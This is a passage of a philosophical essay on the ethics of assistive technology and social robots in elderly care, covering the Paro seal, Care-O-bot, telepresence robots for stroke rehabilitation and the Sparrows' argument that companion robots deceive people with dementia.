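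Weber's position is compatible with this distinction, since he wants people to compare technical with non-technical help and treats the distribution of resources as a matter of justice. His second premise would be more convincing if it included a condition the Schleswig-Holstein authority raises, that people who want to stop using a system must be able to object without suffering a disadvantage. A service can promise that a client who refuses a fall alarm, or who later changes her mind, will keep the visits she already has, even though it cannot guarantee that she will be as safe without the alarm.

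## Human contact and deception

Some people may press their emergency button because they want company. Weber points out that charging for every alarm would burden the sick and deter some people from calling, and that treating them later could cost more than the call-out. Charging only for false alarms would still give people a reason to wait, since a woman with chest pains cannot know in advance whether the cause is her heart or indigestion. Charging only those who pretend would require the carer to decide on each visit whether the person is lying.

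Weber treats faked emergencies as a problem of cost and fairness. Such emergencies would also show that a client can have a working alarm and still see too few people. A regular visit or phone call might prevent some of them for less than a call-out costs, if the service has the staff.

### Losing contact and keeping others out

In their study, Manzeschke and colleagues found signs that assistance systems could change how people care for one another, and that technology could replace fellow feeling. They blame false hopes and misguided expectations for this, not technology itself. In their guidelines, they write that systems should supplement human help and not crowd out personal friendships.

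They are right that the same device can increase or reduce human contact. A video link may give a son an extra chance to see his mother during the week, or an excuse not to visit on Sunday. But contact can also be lost when nobody has false hopes about the technology. A manager who knows that a robot cannot comfort anyone may still buy it to save on staff, and correcting people's expectations would not stop him.

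The brochure also discusses whether people can delegate care to technology, but gives no general answer. It recommends arrangements in which care is not intrusive and self-determination is not used as an excuse to ignore someone's need. A service would be making that excuse if it left a frightened client alone with a tablet because she had once said that she valued her independence.

Sometimes, though, people want others to stay away. Weber writes that every culture has parts of daily life that people find shameful, often including bodily excretions. Technology that lets someone use the toilet without a helper could protect their privacy and, many would say, their dignity. Because what people find shameful varies between cultures, Weber wants developers and care services to understand these differences. He points out that immigrants in Germany grow old too.

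Other writers share this view, according to *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 248 publications on robots that support or provide social contact. Some of these suggest that a robot may intrude less than a carer because it has no personal interest in what it records. One argues that carers and older people may get on better if a robot takes over strenuous tasks such as help in the bathroom.

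But Leineweber and colleagues note that routine tasks such as dressing someone or bringing them things often provide moments of contact. The carers who discussed the shower robot made the same point about washing. A machine is therefore easier to defend for someone who finds help embarrassing and has company at other times than for someone whose only conversation of the day is during the morning wash. It would also have to protect the person from being seen, which a bathroom robot fails to do if it sends camera images to a control room where someone else can watch.

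Leineweber and colleagues also question the common promise that social robots will give carers more time to talk to people. The promise seems contradictory because developers design these robots to take part in social contact themselves. Many of the examples in the literature, such as carrying things or disinfecting door handles, are jobs that simpler machines could do.

### Paro and Care-O-bot in care homes

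Scorna interviewed five people for *Servicerobotik in der Altenpflege*, a chapter of the volume Weber co-edited. Each had worked with one of two robots, Paro or Care-O-bot. Paro is a robot seal that weighs 2.7 kilograms and has sensors under its fur. It responds to touch and sound by moving its head and flippers and making seal noises. At the time it cost 4,799 euros including training, and more than 30 German care homes had bought one. Care-O-bot, a prototype from the Fraunhofer research organisation, is a mobile robot with an arm and a tray. It brings drinks, reminds people to drink and offers games.

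Two of the interviewees ran care homes that had tried one of the robots. A third visited homes with Paro as a paid service, and the remaining two mainly developed or sold the robots.

The three who knew Paro said that it helped withdrawn residents to open up. It reminded many of their own pets, which gave carers a way to start a conversation. Looking after a seemingly helpless baby seal let residents forget their own helplessness for a while. It calmed anxious people, and staff used it with the dying. They also said that carers had to force open the clenched hands of residents with spastic paralysis to wash them, but that the hands loosened almost by themselves when these residents wanted to stroke the fur. Some carers rejected Paro at first because they suspected it was meant to make fools of the residents, but after trying it they at least accepted that it had an effect.

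Care-O-bot had a week-long trial in a care home. Residents initially feared higher costs and care by machines, but many had changed their minds by the end. The drinks service was not ready for everyday use, because it was too slow and could not check whether anyone drank. An unexpected advantage, according to the interviewees, was that residents with dementia felt less pressured by the robot's monotonous reminders than by carers who kept urging them to eat. Those carers had very little time for each resident, so more staff might have had the same effect.

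Scorna concludes that both robots improved residents' well-being and relieved staff, but her interviews are weak evidence for this. At least three of the five people she interviewed made, sold or offered services with the robots, and none were residents. Nobody compared Paro with a soft toy, or with a carer sitting with residents for the same length of time, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention residents received along with Paro.

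All five thought a carer was needed whenever a robot was in use, and the Paro users explicitly rejected leaving a resident alone with it. They also opposed robots in direct care because they found them too impersonal, yet they used Paro for emotional support. Scorna suspects that they saw it as a medium for conversation and hardly as a robot. Using Paro this way takes up staff time. Lisa Frebel reports in another chapter of the volume that carers in Bremen ran into this problem. After a year they found that Paro reached many residents, but they did not have enough people to take it from one to the next.

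### Telepresence robots for stroke patients

Unlike Paro, a telepresence robot puts the user in touch with a real person elsewhere, who can see and talk to them through its screen. Weber's institute tested such robots in the project DeinHaus 4.0. *Telepräsenzroboter in der Schlaganfallrehabilitation* (2022), by Frommeld, Haug, Weber and colleagues, describes the design and the first findings.

Stroke patients in and around the Upper Palatinate, a largely rural part of Bavaria, received a robot at home for six months, starting no earlier than four weeks after the stroke. One model could drive around the home by itself, while the other had a larger screen and mostly stayed in one place. The team formed three groups:

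- patients who trained on their own with apps and could ask for supervision by video
- patients with a fixed weekly plan, regular supervision and video consultations with nurses
- patients who had the same nursing support plus physiotherapy, speech therapy or both through the robot and apps.

Patients received all of this in addition to their regular treatment. The team assigned them to groups according to need, after a detailed assessment and in consultation with doctors. This makes sense for the patients, but the groups are hard to compare because they differed from the start. Every group also had access to telepresence, so the design does not show how patients would have fared without it.

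By December 2021 the team had survey answers from 32 patients, 16 relatives and 17 nurses and therapists, most of whom were not taking part in the trial. In each group, around 80 per cent or more could imagine using such a device. The article gives much lower figures for trial participants, 17 per cent of patients and 20 per cent of relatives. These are hard to reconcile with the totals, so the percentages deserve little weight.

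The 21 interviewees included 12 relatives of stroke patients. Fifteen interviewees saw relief for carers as an advantage, and five mentioned communication and social contacts. Twelve of the 21 would use a robot at home, half of them only under certain conditions, such as proof that it worked reliably. Ten insisted that robots should add to care and not replace it, and six feared that technology would displace contact between carers and patients. Some relatives had asked for therapy by video because the journey to treatment often took more than an hour each way. A robot could spare these families a tiring drive without replacing a home visit, since no therapist was coming to the house.

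Frommeld and colleagues attribute the rejection of such technology to a lack of information and experience. That may be true of the four people who found robots off-putting, but it does not explain the fear of replacement, which concerns what care services and insurers will do once the robots work. Someone who fully understands the device could still have this fear, and Weber's example of the understaffed alarm service gives them a reason for it.

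These findings are about attitudes and don't show whether patients felt less lonely after six months. The scoping review *Facilitators and barriers to using telepresence robots in aged care settings* found that live video gave people a stronger sense of the other person's presence than the telephone did, although some residents preferred an ordinary call.

### Three false beliefs

One person interviewed for DeinHaus 4.0 liked the idea that, with a robot in the house, somebody would always be there to keep watch. But a robot can connect the patient only to someone who has time to answer. People can be wrong about how safe a system makes them, whether a machine cares for them, and what old age is like, and each mistake does a different kind of harm.

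Weber regards feeling safe as part of a good life, but he warns that a system may make people feel safe when they are not. Someone who overestimates how well an alarm protects them may take risks or turn down other help. The provider can correct this misunderstanding fairly easily by telling clients how long a carer usually takes to arrive, including at night.

The false belief about old age comes from advertisements that show energetic old people. Weber criticises these advertisements and wants ethics to challenge such one-sided images, because old age often still means illness, frailty and complete reliance on others. The brochure's guidelines also reject the opposite image of old people as merely deficient. Such images can do harm even when nobody misunderstands a device. For example, a daughter who believes the advertisements may mistake her father's exhaustion for laziness.

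The belief that a machine feels something or cares about its user is different again, because it can be pleasant and no emergency will ever show it to be false. Weber's 2015 chapter lists Paro among its examples but does not discuss whether the robot deceives anyone. Judging by his other arguments, he would probably ask what the user understands and how much human contact she has, but he does not say so there.

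### The argument against companion robots

The classic argument that companion robots deceive people comes from the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). It can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. A robot has no feelings for its user and cannot care about her.
2. It comforts her as a companion only if she believes, at least to some extent, that it does care.
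3. Her comfort therefore rests on a false belief.
4. A good life requires more than pleasant experiences. It also matters whether someone really cares about us.
5. People who give her the robot for this purpose deceive her or take advantage of her self-deception, which is wrong.

The conclusion is that such robots, as companions, do not really improve older people's lives, and that nobody should use them as a substitute for company.

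The second premise is open to doubt, since people can enjoy a robot without being fooled. Frebel reports that the theologian Christopher Scholz thinks healthy people knowingly switch between treating a machine as a living being and treating it as an object. They might say that it is only a robot but that they still treat it well. Theatre audiences do something similar when they cry over a fictional character.

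Kropf (2025), in *Mental Health, AI-based Care Robots and Fair Access to Healthcare*, disputes the fifth premise. Kropf argues that deceiving means concealing the truth or deliberately leading someone to believe something false, and that a machine without consciousness can do neither. Only people, such as designers or company managers, can deceive, and Kropf adds that a care home must make clear to residents that the robot is a machine. Kropf concludes that the charge of deception against robots fails. But the Sparrows' argument requires only that people build or use a robot so that others will mistake it for something else, and Kropf's reply allows for that.

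His positive case is stronger. He argues that people need mental health for most other things they want in life, and cites studies in which robots improved emotional well-being and reduced loneliness. If a robot may help and the person agrees to it, withholding it is hard to justify. Kropf admits that most of these studies were short, so it is unclear what happens when the novelty wears off. He is discussing robots that can talk and move around, such as Pepper and Nao, which he distinguishes from Paro.

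The publications that Leineweber and colleagues reviewed disagree about the value of the comfort robots provide. Some authors argue that robots meet emotional needs only superficially, and that users may get used to the narrow range of feeling a machine can offer. Others reply that the realistic alternative is often no company at all, as it was for many older people during the pandemic. A less common objection is that people may have fewer chances to learn compassion if they leave the care of the vulnerable to machines.

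Leineweber and colleagues find that writers on the subject see both opportunities and dangers in most issues, but mainly danger in deception. They consider it unsettled whether health benefits can justify deceiving people. Some writers use the word "deception" in a way that already implies a wrong, which decides the question by definition. The review describes positions without assessing their quality, so the number of writers who hold a position doesn't show that it is right. Leineweber and colleagues also warn that much of the debate consists of hopes and fears supported by little evidence.

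### A woman who thinks Paro is alive

A woman with dementia might stroke Paro every afternoon and believe that it is a real seal. Scholz thinks that people with dementia can probably no longer switch knowingly between the two ways of seeing a machine, so the comparison with the theatre does not help. Kropf's requirement does not help much either, because the staff can tell her that Paro is a robot, but she may have forgotten ten minutes later. They have not lied to her, yet they know what she believes and count on its effect. Kropf's case for robots also relies on users who consent and know they are dealing with a machine.

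It is less certain that her comfort depends on the mistake. Paro's weight on her lap and its soft fur may relax her whatever she thinks it is, but the pleasure of looking after a helpless animal probably does depend on believing that Paro is one. Staff can learn a little by mentioning in passing that Paro is a robot. If she keeps stroking it happily, the false belief matters less than the Sparrows' argument assumes.

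If her comfort does depend on the belief, much depends on whether the truth could still help her. Someone who can plan her life needs to know who her friends are, because she might otherwise confide in a machine and neglect a neighbour. A woman with advanced dementia may gain nothing from a correction that upsets her each time and she cannot remember. But the mistaken belief can also distress her, since she may worry that the seal is hungry or grieve when someone puts it in a cupboard.

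The head of the home that tested Care-O-bot told Scorna that she rejected robots that look like people or animals, because residents with cognitive impairments could not judge them properly. Excluding such robots would prevent the false belief, but would also remove most of what the Paro users valued.

Under a less drastic rule, staff could offer her Paro but could not tell her it is alive, and they would have to answer honestly if she asked. Strict critics would still call this deception, because the staff would let her keep believing something false. The staff can defend it only if they do it for her sake, and a good test is whether she ends up with more human contact or less. Paro brings her company if a carer sits beside her and asks about the dog she used to have. But if the carer puts the seal on her lap in order to leave the room, she loses a visitor, and the loss may go unnoticed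 because she seems content.
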